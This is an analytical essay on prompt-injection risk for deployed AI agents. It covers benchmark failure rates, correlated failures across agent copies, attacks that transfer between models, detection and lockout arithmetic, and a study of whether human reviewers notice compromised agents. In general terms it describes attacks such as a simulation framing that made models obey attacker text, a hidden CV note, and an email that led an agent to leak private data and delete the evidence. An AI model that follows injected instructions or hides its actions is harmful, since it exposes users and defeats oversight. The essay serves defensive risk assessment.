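| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (earlier version) | 3.1% | – | 20.0% | 37.6% |

Among models from other developers, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest failure rate in the September test, at 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the others failed between 24% and 53% of the time.

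The results depend on the test as well as the model. Opus 5 failed 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts in July and 4.8% in September, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. The models also change quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, judges it moderately more capable than its predecessor. A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to trick, since Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between capability and resistance to injection in their contest, which could have been due to chance.

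### Why real attempts are not independent

Every 15-attempt rate in the table is lower than the formula predicts. Rounding could explain this for Fable 5.1, but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose actual rate is about half the prediction. The rates are probably lower because some attacks and scenarios are much easier than others, so an attacker who has failed once is more likely to be facing a hard one.

Another test in Anthropic's system card shows this more clearly. Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, made 200 attempts to inject instructions in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, 2.68% of its attempts succeeded. If each attempt had had a 2.68% chance of success, Shade would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 39 or all 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 27, and all 200 attempts failed in each of the other 13.

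Suppose, for example, that an agent fails 10% of the time in one scenario out of 20 and never fails in the other 19. Its average failure rate is 0.5%. An attacker who makes 100 attempts in a single scenario, without knowing which one is weak, has about a 5% chance of success, while the formula predicts 39% from the average rate. But if he can move between scenarios, such as from invoices to payroll to travel refunds, he will eventually find the weak one.

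Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts, because they learn from failure. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, the first-attempt success rate against GPT-5.5 implies a 27% chance of at least one success in 64 independent attempts, but the program that revised its attacks succeeded 65% of the time. Against Claude Sonnet 5, however, the formula's 73% estimate was too high, and the program succeeded only 31% of the time.

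So the formula's estimate is a useful starting point but can be far too high or too low. A company would do better to look for tests that allow about as many attempts as it expects from a real attacker and let the attacker revise their methods.

### When many copies fail together

A large company may run hundreds of copies of the same agent. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, instead of targeting one user, and compromise every agent that summarises it. This is somewhat too pessimistic, since a model doesn't always respond to the same text in the same way. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, but many didn't. An email that works on half the copies would still compromise 500 inboxes.

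People differ from one another more than AI agents do, so they are less likely to fail at the same time. Suppose two workforces have 100 operators each, and every operator in a workforce receives the same attack email each day. In the first, each person has a 1% chance of falling for it, independently of the others. The second consists of 100 copies of an agent that always respond identically, and one email in 100 fools them all.

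| | 100 people who fail independently | 100 copies that fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Worst day in a typical year of 250 working days | 4 or 5 failures | 100 failures |

If each failure costs $2,000, each workforce has an expected loss of $500,000 a year. But the first loses about $10,000 on its worst day, while the second loses $200,000. A small company might survive losing $10,000 in a day but not $200,000.

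Failing together can be safer, though. Suppose all 100 operators know the same password, and the attacker needs only one of them to reveal it. He gets it from the people on 63% of days, because they fail independently and each one gives him another chance. The agents all fail on the same days, so he gets it from them on only 1%.

Real workforces are less extreme than these two. People share weaknesses too, such as the interest in vacation policy that UC San Diego Health's drill exploited. Copies of an agent can also differ in their instructions and tools.

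### Whether different models have the same weaknesses

A company might try to avoid simultaneous failures by using several models. This would help only if attacks that work on one model usually fail on the others. Dziemian and colleagues tested this by running 2,679 successful attacks from their contest on all 13 contest models and two others.

The 44 attacks in this set that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5. A company that adds weaker models to a strong one may therefore gain little protection, because attacks that work on the strong model will often work on the weaker ones, which are also vulnerable to attacks that the strong one resists.

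One participant's method worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models from several developers. It presented the task as a simulation with its own controls, which led models to treat the attacker's text as instructions from someone in charge. The participant changed only a few words for each target. Dziemian and colleagues think the method worked because of how developers train models to follow instructions, rather than a fault in any one model.

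But the method didn't work every time in those 21 scenarios. It had 63 recorded successes in total, and four other methods that spread across models worked in only three to eight scenarios each. The contest may also exaggerate transfer, because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another. Criminals can do the same, so the contest still shows that using several models is poor protection against someone with a good attack.

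### Whether one correction protects every copy

Supporters of agents can reply that one update can fix every copy, and recent updates have helped. Fable 5.1 failed far less often than Fable 5 in Gray Swan's test. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios when it ran in Anthropic's software.

But fixing one model may not fix every model that the agent uses. Fable 5.1 has filters meant to stop people from using it for hacking, and when a request looks dangerous, they can pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the coding test with Shade, Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid answers. Attacks succeeded 9.77% of the time when it answered and in none of the 369 cases where Fable 5.1 did. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the filters may have diverted the most dangerous attacks. But VentureBeat reports that Shade's attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.03% of the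 time in an earlier coding test, so the older model does seem to be the main problem.

As a result, 9.26% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded overall, compared with 0.3% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning, which never used the older model. A company that upgraded from Sonnet 5 to Fable 5.1 for coding could have made its agent easier to attack.

A correction may also work only until attackers improve. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version of Shade, which had a 90.93% success rate against Opus 5, compared with 2.68% for the original. It succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real attacks because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the test scenarios. Even so, a weakness that a better attacker finds remains in every copy of the model until the developer corrects it.

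### Whether companies can limit access and block repeated attempts

A company can also restrict what the agent does without waiting for the developer, and Anthropic has some evidence that this works. In a test of browser agents, Anthropic tried 10 attacks in each of 110 scenarios, and 2.64% of the attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without safeguards. None succeeded when Anthropic turned on a mode that checks incoming text for injected instructions and blocks dangerous actions.

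The rule of three puts the true failure rate below 0.3% if the 1,100 attempts were independent, but only below 2.7% if the 10 attempts in each scenario were effectively one attack repeated. The attacks were also easier to defend against than a determined criminal's would be, because Anthropic developed them using the older Opus 4.7 and didn't adapt them to the new safeguards.

Another reply is that nobody would let an attacker try 1,000 times. Suppose a company detects each failed attempt with probability *d* and then shuts the attacker out. He keeps trying until he either succeeds or gets caught. His probability of succeeding first is

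*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

If *p* is 0.5% and the company detects 10% of failed attempts, the attacker succeeds 4.8% of the time. Without detection, he would almost certainly succeed eventually. Even a weak detector can therefore help a lot, if the company blocks him once he is caught. If he can return under 20 different email addresses, and the company treats each as a new sender, his chance of success rises to more than 60%.

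An attacker who can keep trying may still succeed if a detector only blocks individual attempts. In Anthropic's test with the stronger version of Shade, checks on incoming text cut the success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. But Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the checks. Shade could make all 200 attempts, however often the checks stopped it. A company that shut the attacker out after a few failures might do much better, but the test didn't measure this.

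Attackers can also hide repeated attempts by spreading them across targets. The person who sent Irarrázaval's assistant 20 variations in four minutes would be easy to spot, but if someone sent one email to each of 1,000 companies, no single company would notice a pattern. If all the companies use the same model, the attacker can learn from the replies and improve the attack. The model's developer or an email provider might see the pattern, but only if it looks for similar messages across customers.

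Employees already provide some of this protection when they report phishing. A company that replaces most of its staff with agents loses much of it unless the agents report suspicious emails too.

### Whether anyone notices a successful attack

The cost of a failure also depends on how long it goes unnoticed. If an agent starts paying a false supplier $2,000 a month, the company loses $2,000 if someone notices after the first payment and $24,000 if nobody notices for a year. Many companies therefore want a person to review the agent's work.

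Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice when an attacker has compromised their agent. They gave 303 participants an agent to help with ordinary tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate or answering email. Each participant did three of nine tasks, all of which contained an attack. In the hiring task, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking. In the email task, a malicious message made the agent send out private information and then delete the evidence. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

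Participants who had seen only a general warning at the start noticed something unusual 8.6% of the time and correctly described the attack 2.7% of the time. A small reminder beside each of the agent's replies raised the share who noticed something to 20%. An alert that interrupted the task when the agent produced suspicious output raised that share to 25% and raised the share who correctly described the attack to 17.2%.

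The often-quoted 2.7% therefore applies to people given the weakest warning. The percentages are also less precise than they look, because the paper gives the three group sizes as about 100 each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another.

Alerts helped most when participants could easily check the agent's work. The share who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in the email task. Some participants took the alerts as a sign that the system was well protected and trusted it more. Technical experts noticed slightly fewer attacks than other participants, but the groups were so small that this may be due to chance.

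Real reviewers might do better. The participants were trying to finish a task, and nobody had told them that catching attacks was part of the job. They also had no money or reputation at risk. But the experiment's alerts appeared when there was an attack, while a real detector would miss some attacks and interrupt people over harmless messages. After enough false alarms, reviewers might stop paying attention, as AI Now fears.

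### Comparing a person, an agent and an agent with a reviewer

The study is evidence of how well people review agents, but its 97% figure is weak evidence of how often they would fall for attacks if they did the job alone. The participants relied on an agent that the attacker had already compromised, and some of the attacks wouldn't have worked without it. For example, people who read the CVs themselves wouldn't have seen the hidden note.

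If an agent falls for a share *a* of attacks and its reviewer stops a share *r* of those failures before they do harm, attacks succeed at a rate of *a*(1 − *r*). Suppose an agent falls for 4% of attacks and an employee working alone falls for 3%. A reviewer who stops 8.6% of the agent's failures reduces its rate to 3.7%, still higher than the employee's. A reviewer who stops 25% reduces it to 3%, so the company would be paying for both an agent and a reviewer to match the employee's failure rate.

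Even this may be optimistic, because people may notice a failure too late to prevent it. In the email task, the agent might already have sent the private information by the time a participant saw that something was wrong. A reviewer can prevent that only if the agent has to wait for approval before it acts.

Reviewers can be much more useful when they can see the problem, as the people who watched OpenAI's browsing agent often could in the experiment by Tang and colleagues. But in the email task, the attack removed the evidence that would have made reviewers suspicious.

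A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary depends on the agent to reveal its own mistake. For large payments, a company could instead have the reviewer check the bank details against its own records and phone the supplier on a number it already has. This takes longer, but it can catch a false invoice even when the agent's summary looks normal.
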